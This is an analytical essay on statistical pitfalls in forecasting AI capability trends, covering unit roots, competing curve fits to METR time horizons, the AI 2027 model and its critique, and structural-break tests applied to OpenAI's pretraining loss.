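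A more direct check is to test for a unit root, which a series has if its shocks never die out, as in a random walk. The most common test, the Dickey–Fuller test, takes a unit root as its null hypothesis and rejects it if there is enough evidence that the series returns to its trend. With 12 points and a trend, the test statistic has to fall below about −3.9 to reject at the 5% level. If half of each error disappeared by the next model, a typical value would be between −2 and −3, so the test would usually fail to reject a unit root. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series, often 15 or 20 points long, much too short for these tests.

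Some analysts keep the fitted line but replace its standard errors with robust ones, which use the correlation between residuals to widen the interval. This works well in long series where the effect of each error fades over later models. In the 12-point walk, a version that uses only the correlation between consecutive models' residuals would typically increase the standard error by less than a fifth, although it should be almost four times the original. The forecast would also still start from the fitted line.

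Differencing, which means analysing changes instead of values, is a stronger correction. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on two other economic series from 1947 to 1962, which has about the same number of data points as many AI series. Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of variables and can fall below zero, was 0.99 for the values and −0.03 for the changes.

The regression on changes has to include a constant for average growth. Without one, two unrelated series that both rise will still appear related, because their average changes are both positive. Lafond and colleagues left it out and acknowledged that differencing therefore did not protect them well against spurious results. In about half of their technologies, the regression on values had a Durbin–Watson statistic below R².

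Differencing also magnifies measurement error, since each change contains the errors of two models. Granger and Newbold tested random walks with independent noise added, which resemble a capability series measured with error. Tests on the changes gave false positives 7% to 13% of the time, far less often than tests on the values (64% to 90%) but still about twice the intended rate.

### Which description fits AI?

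There is a good case for modelling training compute with a fixed trend line, at least over short periods. A company that trains one unusually large model can make the next one smaller, so much of a single run's deviation from the line should fade in later runs. But the number of chips the company owns changes more slowly, and a shortage or a new data centre can affect several models in a row.

Capability looks more like a random walk, because developers keep what they learn. In the three measures where Epoch AI found an acceleration, the arrival of reasoning models also brought a one-off jump, and later reasoning models built on the higher level. A fixed line with temporary scatter cannot produce a lasting jump. But this is a single episode, and neither process explains the faster growth that came with it, because both assume a constant average growth rate.

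Measurement error has the opposite effect. If lucky runs make a model's score too high, that luck doesn't carry over to the next model. Suppose capability has permanent quarterly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and each measurement adds an independent error of the same size. The measured quarterly changes will have a standard deviation of 0.52 doublings. Treating all of that variation as permanent gives a three-year range of 5.8 doublings each way. Separating the two sources, with the same multiplier, gives about 3.8 doublings each way, or a factor of 14.

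The random walk is also unreliable when the first or last score is noisy, and the latest scores in METR's series are. Its estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the ten models in the middle have no effect on it. An error in the last score affects both the starting point of the forecast and the drift.

Some measurement errors do carry over from one model to the next. When METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with 1.1, Costa compared seven systems measured on both and found that a gap of one doubling on the old scale became about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If an analyst joins old and new results without converting them, this distortion affects every later point.

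Eleven quarterly changes are too few to estimate reliably how much of the variation is permanent. One method is to compare the gap between actual and expected growth over a quarter with the gap over a year. The two gaps have the same variance if the variation is pure scatter around a line, but the yearly gap has four times the variance if it is a random walk. However, 11 quarterly changes contain only two complete, non-overlapping years. Another method is to check whether changes partly reverse, as measurement error should make them do. In the example above, the correlation between neighbouring changes should be about −0.33, but with 11 changes a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.6 to be distinguishable from zero.

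Farmer and Lafond dealt with this shortage by pooling data from 53 technologies. AI forecasters can't do the same with the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, because these mostly measure the same models, and an advance such as reasoning shifts all three at once. There is also little reason to use their value of 0.63, since averaging costs over a year can by itself make neighbouring changes look related.

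For capability forecasts more than a year ahead, the random walk is the safer starting point. It may exaggerate the uncertainty when much of the variation is measurement error, but the fixed line assumes that past breakthroughs and setbacks have no lasting effect, which is hard to believe when each model builds on the last. A forecaster with only a dozen models should publish both ranges, because the data can't be used to tell which assumption is right. In the example, the three-year uncertainty is a factor of 4 with the fixed line and 48 with the random walk.

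## Choosing among curves that fit the past equally well

The fixed line and the random walk both assume a constant average growth rate, but growth could instead keep speeding up or slow towards a ceiling. Curves of all three kinds can fit the same dozen points equally well and then diverge within a few years. A prediction interval around any one of them doesn't account for this divergence.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

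The usual S-curve is the logistic, here with a ceiling K:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

At the inflection date t₀, H is exactly half of K and growth in absolute terms is fastest. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to

H(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀) · e^(r·t)

Well before its inflection, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection time t₀ is approximately exponential, with a starting level of K·e^(−r·t₀). Early data can determine r and the starting level, but many pairs of K and t₀ give the same starting level. If the quantity doubles twice a year, a curve with a ceiling 100 times higher and an inflection 3.3 years later has almost the same early values.

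The S-curve falls below its original exponential gradually. At any date, its percentage shortfall equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 doublings |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings |
| 30% | 0.51 doublings |
| 50% | 1 doubling |

Suppose the best time horizon is now 10 hours and began by doubling twice a year. A curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours differ today by 0.15 doublings, measured relative to the exponential each began on. That gap is too small to see when the scatter is 0.5 doublings, as in the 12-model example. Yet the first curve is at 10% of its ceiling and only 19 months from its inflection. Three years from now it gives 88 hours, while the second gives about 600.

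METR did not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling when only the left side of the curve has been observed. It also saw no sign that growth was slowing.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by assuming a ceiling, but then the assumption may decide the answer. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, came with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. As part of that work, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would score 1.5, the estimated level of the best human. They set the ceiling at 2.0 and reported that anything from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, points out that every value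 in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve implied that RE-Bench scores were already near their maximum, a result titotal didn't believe either.

### Four curves through METR's results

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to METR's results in early 2026. Each curve described how the ability of AI models changed with release date. Moss used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions and gives a probability for each possible answer, to estimate the models' abilities and the trend in one step. Each task had its own difficulty, centred on the value expected from its human completion time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

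The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with the 95% range in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecasting model by the *AI 2027* team, who use it as the point at which AI can replace a company's whole coding staff.

| Curve for ability | Coefficients | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
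| Quadratic, which steepens | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law, which can steepen or flatten | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating, an S-curve in ability | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fit the past about equally well. For the 125-year threshold, the linear and quadratic curves give average dates 31 months apart, which is more than the full width of the linear curve's 95% range. The saturating curve gives no meaningful date. For the one-month threshold, the average dates from the three rising curves are within 10 months of one another, so the choice of curve matters less for nearer targets.

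Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed close to the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. However, the fitted power law steepened, which made slower-than-exponential growth unlikely.

METR staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. They guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The four curves still had similar scores, but the longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Checking whether the kink is real requires a test for a change of pace.

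The replies also disputed Moss's claim that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a typical two-hour task does worse on a randomly chosen one. Moss had assumed that METR measured success on typical tasks. METR staff answered that their curve uses every task of a given length, including hard ones, and Moss withdrew that description of METR's method. Moss's method gave a horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition is the right one, but had built a similar model whose results were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimates of how long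 tasks take people as real differences in difficulty.

This dispute is about the level of the series, but its effect on a forecast depends on the curve. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the forecast date for one-month tasks at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve and by 11 on the quadratic, because a steepening curve makes up a drop in level faster.

Moss warns that all the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler's later check suggests that this matters little for the average doubling time, but an error that grows with task length could still change the shape of the trend. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could do the same. A forecaster who fits a steepening curve through the burst of growth in that range would be extrapolating a feature of the tasks.

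### What information criteria measure

Information criteria guard against overfitting by charging for each coefficient in a curve. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

- AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
- BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of estimated coefficients, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the observed data. Lower scores are better. With data on 12 AI models (n = 12), BIC adds a penalty of 2.48 per coefficient and AIC adds 2. AIC's penalty is too small in small samples, and a standard correction increases it.

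In the 12-model example, an analyst could use these criteria to choose between a straight line and a quadratic. The table shows how often each criterion would lead the analyst to choose the quadratic when the true trend is straight, and how often when its slope rises from 1.6 to 2.4 doublings a year over the data.

| Criterion | Cut in squared residuals needed to justify the bend | Picks the quadratic when the trend is straight | Picks it when the slope rises |
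|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 15% | 23% | 32% |
| BIC | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| AIC with small-sample correction | 33% | 7% | 12% |

None of the criteria separates the two cases well, even though their three-year forecasts differ widely. If a criterion selected the straight line, it would mostly be because of the penalty for the extra coefficient.

Moss compared the curves using a leave-one-out score. The analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the missing observation. The score is the sum of these logarithms over all observations, and higher is better. The scores of Moss's four curves differed by at most about 6 points, or about 3 with the older models included. Such differences are hard to interpret without their standard errors, and Moss treated the curves as tied.

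A leave-one-out score measures how well a curve predicts points it was not fitted to, but most of those points have neighbours on both sides. The curve has to extrapolate forward only when the omitted point is the newest. In joint fits of tasks and models, the analyst usually leaves out a single success or failure. This tests the trend even less, because the model's ability can still be estimated from its other results.

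AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new observations at the same dates as the old ones. BIC approximates how strongly the existing data support each candidate, assuming that one of them is right. Neither formula includes the date of the forecast, so a curve gets the same score whether the forecaster extends it by a month or by ten years. The criteria are useful for rejecting curves that fit badly or have coefficients that barely improve the fit. To test extrapolation, a forecaster has to fit the curves to earlier data and check their predictions against later data.

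The scores are also comparable only between fits to the same quantity. A fit to raw time horizons and a fit to their logarithms have different kinds of error, so the analyst has to convert one before comparing them.

### An S-curve that newer models passed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, before the paper appeared, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit puts it far in the future.

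Part of the difference comes from the scale used for fitting. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of time horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the raw time horizons, so the latest few models almost entirely determine its shape. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was never meant to minimize that error. They also say a key limitation is that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it. They aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and accepted that continued exponential growth was too.

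The fitted logistic curve implies a ceiling that can be tested against later models. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) collected METR's estimates from around that date, which were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The ceiling should be about twice those estimates, or between three and four hours.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model isn't among the 15. The estimate's interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Cotra gave the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3. That estimate comes from METR's newer task suite, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. The same adjustment would lift the ceiling to between five and six hours, just inside the interval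 for Opus 4.6, so that model alone was weak evidence against the curve. By November, when Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements, the best models could finish work that takes a human about a week, so a ceiling of a few hours is no longer tenable.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, in which a model's time horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning:

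time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The November results show no levelling.

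Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau only if breakthroughs stop, so a defender could reply that another breakthrough arrived and add a third S-curve. The forecast would then depend on how many S-curves are still to come, and past time horizons contain no information about that. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

They also prove that a simple product of evenly spaced S-curves rises for a long time before levelling off. This result gives less support than it might seem to, because a simple product can't produce the shortening doubling time that METR's data have shown since 2023. On a log scale, a logistic curve only ever gets flatter, and so does any product of logistic curves. The fitted version can produce a shortening doubling time because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then a great deal.

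### The curve in *AI 2027*

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* assigned a 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remaining probability to exponential growth. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

If each doubling takes a fraction d of the time of the previous one, n doublings take

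T·(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

where T is the first doubling time. With d below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), however large n becomes. For T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table leaves out a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
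|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves differ by less than 0.3 doublings after one year, which is well within ordinary scatter, but after three years they differ by more than 7 doublings, a factor of more than 150.

titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the 45 months doesn't depend on the starting time horizon. AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would still reach a trillion years before the end of 2029. The original model also treated d as exactly 0.9, with no uncertainty, although the end date is very sensitive to it. Raising d to 0.95 would move the date from 45 months to 90.

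Titotal fitted two steepening three-coefficient curves to METR's points to show how little the data constrained the choice of curve. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about why it might be right, and got dates for superhuman coding from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. Titotal argued that a curve needs either strong theoretical support or a demonstrated match with data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither.

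The forecasters answered in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that recent acceleration was weak evidence for theirs. They defended faster-than-exponential growth on two theoretical grounds:

- AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Reaching infinity at a finite level of development requires growth faster than any exponential.
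- Long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to another. Once AI has those skills, going from one year to two should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

The first argument is sound if such AI is possible and its success rate stays at or above 80% as tasks get longer. But it implies only that the curve must steepen at some point. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before the end, which the forecasters call conceivable but unlikely. Titotal doubts the second argument because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long ones.

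The forecasters replied to the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a fair answer, but it means that the two inputs can't be chosen separately and that the forecast depends on matching them correctly.

The forecasters thanked titotal for finding a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing that bug alone moved the median for superhuman coding by nine months. Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters kept the curve and concluded that they should have given it more than 45%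 weight.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, also drew on experience with coding projects to compare the difficulty of doublings at different lengths, without first working out what the answers implied for d. They implied a d of 0.93 from hours to weeks and 0.7 from weeks to years. By these estimates, a curve with one constant d is too steep for short tasks and too shallow for long ones. The forecasters kept a constant d for simplicity, with a median of 0.92.

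*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's revised model, still uses a faster-than-exponential trend but lets users switch to an exponential or slower one. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Most of that change came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it, so the later dates don't show that titotal was right about the curve.

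The choice of curve still mattered in the new model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that changing the parameter d alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine d.

### Showing, averaging or choosing

One remedy is to publish the forecast under several curves, as Moss and titotal did. This shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve and requires no judgement about which curve is right. However, a range from "next year" to "never" is little help to someone who has to make a decision, and a plot gives every curve the same prominence, including ones that nobody believes (titotal endorsed none of the six).

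A forecaster can combine the curves into a single forecast by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. If Moss's linear and quadratic curves get equal weight and their distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the combined 95% range for 125-year tasks runs from about late 2028 to mid-2033, wider than either curve's own range. Averaging the two central dates instead would give spring 2031, which is before the linear curve's 95% range begins.

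Giving the saturating curve a third of the weight moves the median from about autumn 2031 to mid-2032. The forecast then has no upper 95% limit, because it includes a one-third probability that AI never reaches the target. Reporting only the dates from curves that reach the target relies on an unstated assumption that AI will reach it.

The objection to averaging is that the weights are mostly opinion. An analyst can calculate them from AIC, making each weight proportional to e^(−AIC/2). But if two curves fit equally well and one has an extra coefficient, the simpler curve gets 73% of the weight and the other gets 27%, purely because of the coefficient count. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on which curves the analyst includes. Two of Moss's four curves steepen, so equal weighting gives faster-than-exponential growth a weight of 50%. Without the power law, which is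 one of those two, the weight would be 33%.

Theory can narrow the list of curves, especially when it fixes something that the data can't. Kwa's alternative model drops the time horizon and predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. That share follows an S-curve with a known ceiling, since it can't exceed 100%. But a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% never reaches full automation, so the AI Futures model by default lets its curve for coding level off at 105%, which gives full automation a date. Kwa calls that figure somewhat arbitrary.

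Even when a curve's ceiling is known, its steepness has to be guessed. METR's simpler model assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase of between about 4.5× and 67× in effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency). Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier years but thought this probably impossible, because AI had automated little of the research before 2025.

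Theory also tends to indicate which way a trend will bend but not how much or when, and people with different theories choose different curves. The argument from infinite time horizons supports a steepening curve, while the observation that most technologies eventually level off supports an S-curve. For a forecast several years ahead, averaging with stated weights is the best of the three remedies, provided the forecaster also publishes the result under each curve so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

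## Testing whether the pace has changed

When Moss added older models to METR's time horizons, the longer series showed a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. If the kink is real, a line through the whole series is too shallow and predicts milestones too late, but if it is only scatter, fitting only the recent models discards most of the evidence. Economists call a change in the level or slope of a trend a structural break, and their tests for structural breaks can be applied to AI series, though with some difficulty.

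### A break at a date fixed in advance

The oldest of these tests comes from Gregory Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960). The analyst picks a date, fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would allow:

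F = ((R₁ − R₂)/q) / (R₂/(n − 2q))

R₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and R₂ is the same sum around the two lines. n is the number of models, and q is the number of coefficients that may change, here two (level and slope).

In the example of 12 models released a quarter apart with a scatter of 0.5 doublings, R₁ is 2.5. Suppose fitting two lines reduces the sum of squared residuals to 1.5. Then F is (1.0/2)/(1.5/8), or 2.67. If the pace had not changed, F would be at least that large about 13% of the time. F must reach 4.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so the two lines would have to reduce the sum by 53%.

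The Chow test detects a jump in level as well as a change in slope. An analyst who cares only about the pace can force the two lines to meet at the break, which leaves one coefficient to test. Even then, the test has little power in a short series. If the true pace before the break is 2 doublings a year and the break comes midway through the 12 models, the pace has to rise to about 4.1 doublings a year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With only three models after the break, it has to rise to about 5.3.

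### Searching for the date

A test for a change in trend at a given date has a 5% false-positive rate only if the date was chosen for a reason independent of the data, such as a product launch or a new law. Analysts usually see a bend in the chart and test the date where it occurs. This is a form of multiple testing, because they have already compared the possible dates by eye and picked the one where the change looks clearest.

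A sup-F test makes that search explicit. The analyst computes F at every candidate date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the data, and keeps the largest value. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. Stock and Watson's textbook *Introduction to Econometrics* lists the resulting thresholds. The table compares the textbook's 5% thresholds with those for a date fixed in advance, both for large samples.

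| Coefficients that may change | Threshold for F, date fixed | Threshold for F, date searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 4.71 |

Searching for the break date roughly doubles the threshold. With one coefficient, the threshold with a search exceeds even the 1% threshold for a fixed date (6.63). An analyst who searches but still uses the fixed-date threshold will report a break in roughly a third of series that have none.

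### What trends and short series do to the thresholds

Andrews derived these critical values for data without a time trend. In a trend regression, the explanatory variable is the release date, which keeps increasing, so the maximum of F has a different distribution. Uneven release dates add to the problem. If half of the models in a series come from its last year, a break halfway through the models falls about a year before the end of the period, however long the period is.

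The thresholds are also too low for a dozen models. With 12 models and at least three on each side of the break, there are seven possible break dates. F exceeds 5.86 by chance 2.7% of the time at any one date, so the false positive rate across all seven could be as high as 19%. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 9.76, and fitting two lines instead of one would then have to reduce the sum of squared residuals by 71%. This correction is stricter than necessary because F values at neighbouring dates are highly correlated.

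The better remedy is to simulate the threshold, as for the search over 36 analyses. The simulations use straight trends, the real release dates and the estimated scatter. The resulting threshold accounts for the trend, the spacing of the releases and the small sample, provided that the simulated scatter is the same kind as in the real data.

That condition is hard to meet when shocks carry over from one model to the next. A random walk with a constant average step wanders above and below any straight line, and two lines will often fit it much better than one. The analyst can instead compare the average change between models before and after the suspected break. With quarterly shocks of 0.5 doublings and a break at a known date near the middle, the average pace would have to rise from 2 to about 5.8 doublings a year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few claims of acceleration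 in AI involve a change that large.

### A smooth bend sets off the same test

Rejecting the single line doesn't show that the pace changed suddenly. Andrews proved that his tests have some power against every way the coefficients might vary over time, including gradual drift. If the trend bends smoothly, the probability of rejection approaches 1 as data accumulate.

An F-test comparing one straight line with two can reject the single line even when the trend curves smoothly and has no break. If the trend is quadratic, its slope rises steadily, and the gap between the curve and the best straight line grows with the square of the period covered. Fitting a separate line to each half of the period therefore cuts the gaps to a quarter and the squared gaps to a sixteenth, which removes 15/16 of the squared error caused by the curvature. The scatter around the curve stays the same size, so F grows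 in proportion to the number of models and eventually passes any threshold.

Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1 to 4 doublings a year over the 2.75 years of the example. With about 30 models, a Chow test at the midpoint rejects the single line 80% of the time. The analyst would then report that the pace rose from 1.75 to 3.25 doublings a year (1.86×) at the midpoint, although there was no abrupt change then.

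Fitting a smooth curve and a kinked line to the same data seldom shows whether the pace changed gradually or suddenly, because the two shapes are so similar. Over a period centred on the kink, their correlation is 0.97 once the straight-line trend is removed. Their forecasts differ more. In the year after the data end, the smooth curve rises by about 4.5 doublings and the kinked line by 3.25.

### An alarm with many false alarms

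*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a method for detecting accelerations in AI capability. The researchers simulated histories in which model capability suddenly started to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores from these histories, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted two joined lines to the frontier, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope divided by the first exceeded a threshold.

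With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised an alarm in 38% of histories with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. It is both fast and prone to false alarms because it uses only the ratio of the slopes and ignores how uncertain that ratio is. A line fitted to two or three months of new models can easily be twice as steep by chance. If 10 of 100 series accelerated and the method caught all ten, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so more than three-quarters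 of its alarms would be wrong. The researchers call the method fairly ad hoc. They recommend it for flagging cases to investigate, and suggest that sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks as data accumulate, might do better.

On real benchmark data, the method put the break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a speed-up of 1.95×, which was just below the threshold of 2 for flagging an acceleration. Whether the estimate falls just above or just below 2 means little, because it comes from a few dozen noisy points and is compatible with a true ratio well above or well below 2. Agreement with another series is more informative. Kwa and colleagues had found that METR's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75×.

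The first reasoning models, which are usually credited with the speed-up, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The gap may only reflect uncertainty in the estimated date, since moving the break by a few months barely changes the fit. Or something else may have started the speed-up. Epoch AI, which also found an acceleration at about that time, notes that several changes arrived within a few months of one another: more computation used while answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and models that write out their reasoning.

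### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest recent break is in OpenAI's loss series, where Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR found that the decline steepened from 0.022 to 0.156 a year in February 2026, a factor of 7.1. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code.

Fitting two joined lines requires estimating a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break, plus a fifth number for the scatter. Cotra and Denain excluded an internal OpenAI model, so if the 13 models include it, the fit has 12 points and eight degrees of freedom. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out before the break, which leaves no more than about seven points to determine the second slope and help place the break. Those points cover well under a year of a four-year series.

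Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the whole change. Six months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.078, as much as three and a half years at the old rate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in the data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, then steady improvement from GPT-5.3 and a huge leap by GPT-6.2. The internal model, which did not affect the fitted lines, has an even lower loss.

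The factor of seven is much less certain than the change itself, because the earlier slope is close to zero and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable ratio. METR's own range is 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. If the later slope is held at 0.156 a year, that whole range corresponds to earlier slopes between 0.016 and 0.039. The difference between the slopes, about 0.13 a year, is a better single figure to use.

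A change of tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, could have made early progress look slower than it was. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, each harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerate the later speed-up. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is a small sample.

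Progress in the earlier period was less steady than a straight line implies. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. GPT-4.5 was unusually large. A developer can evidently move one model far from the trend by training a bigger one, and several such decisions in a row could produce a kink in the trend.

### Two years of work arriving at once

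*gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes roughly this reply (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used its increased computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

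gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. In a break test the null hypothesis is a single straight line. The relevant null here is a developer whose underlying progress was steady but whose releases were late. Such a developer's series has a real kink, which a Chow or sup-F test would correctly detect, and yet the kink tells a forecaster almost nothing about the future pace.

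The two explanations predict different rates of decline. METR's lines together give a total fall of about 0.16 from late 2022 to September 2026, an average of 0.043 a year. If delayed work explains the break, the decline should slow towards roughly that average once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If research itself has sped up, the decline should stay near 0.156 a year or steepen. Another year of models would help considerably in deciding between the two.

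Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to gw's account. In an update reported by Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If the pause accounts for much of OpenAI's break, a company without a long pause should show a smaller break, as Anthropic does. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the acceleration that remains at Anthropic. The companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

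### Why loss and capability indices disagree

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, departs from its trend in early 2026. If a much better pretrained model is also much more capable, at least one of the two indices should have risen above its trend.

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR offer a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use the additional text they write while working through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so getting better at using this text can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between this ability and the one the loss measures has varied over time among OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

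Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of frontier progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic's models, for which large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal and left the loss almost unchanged.

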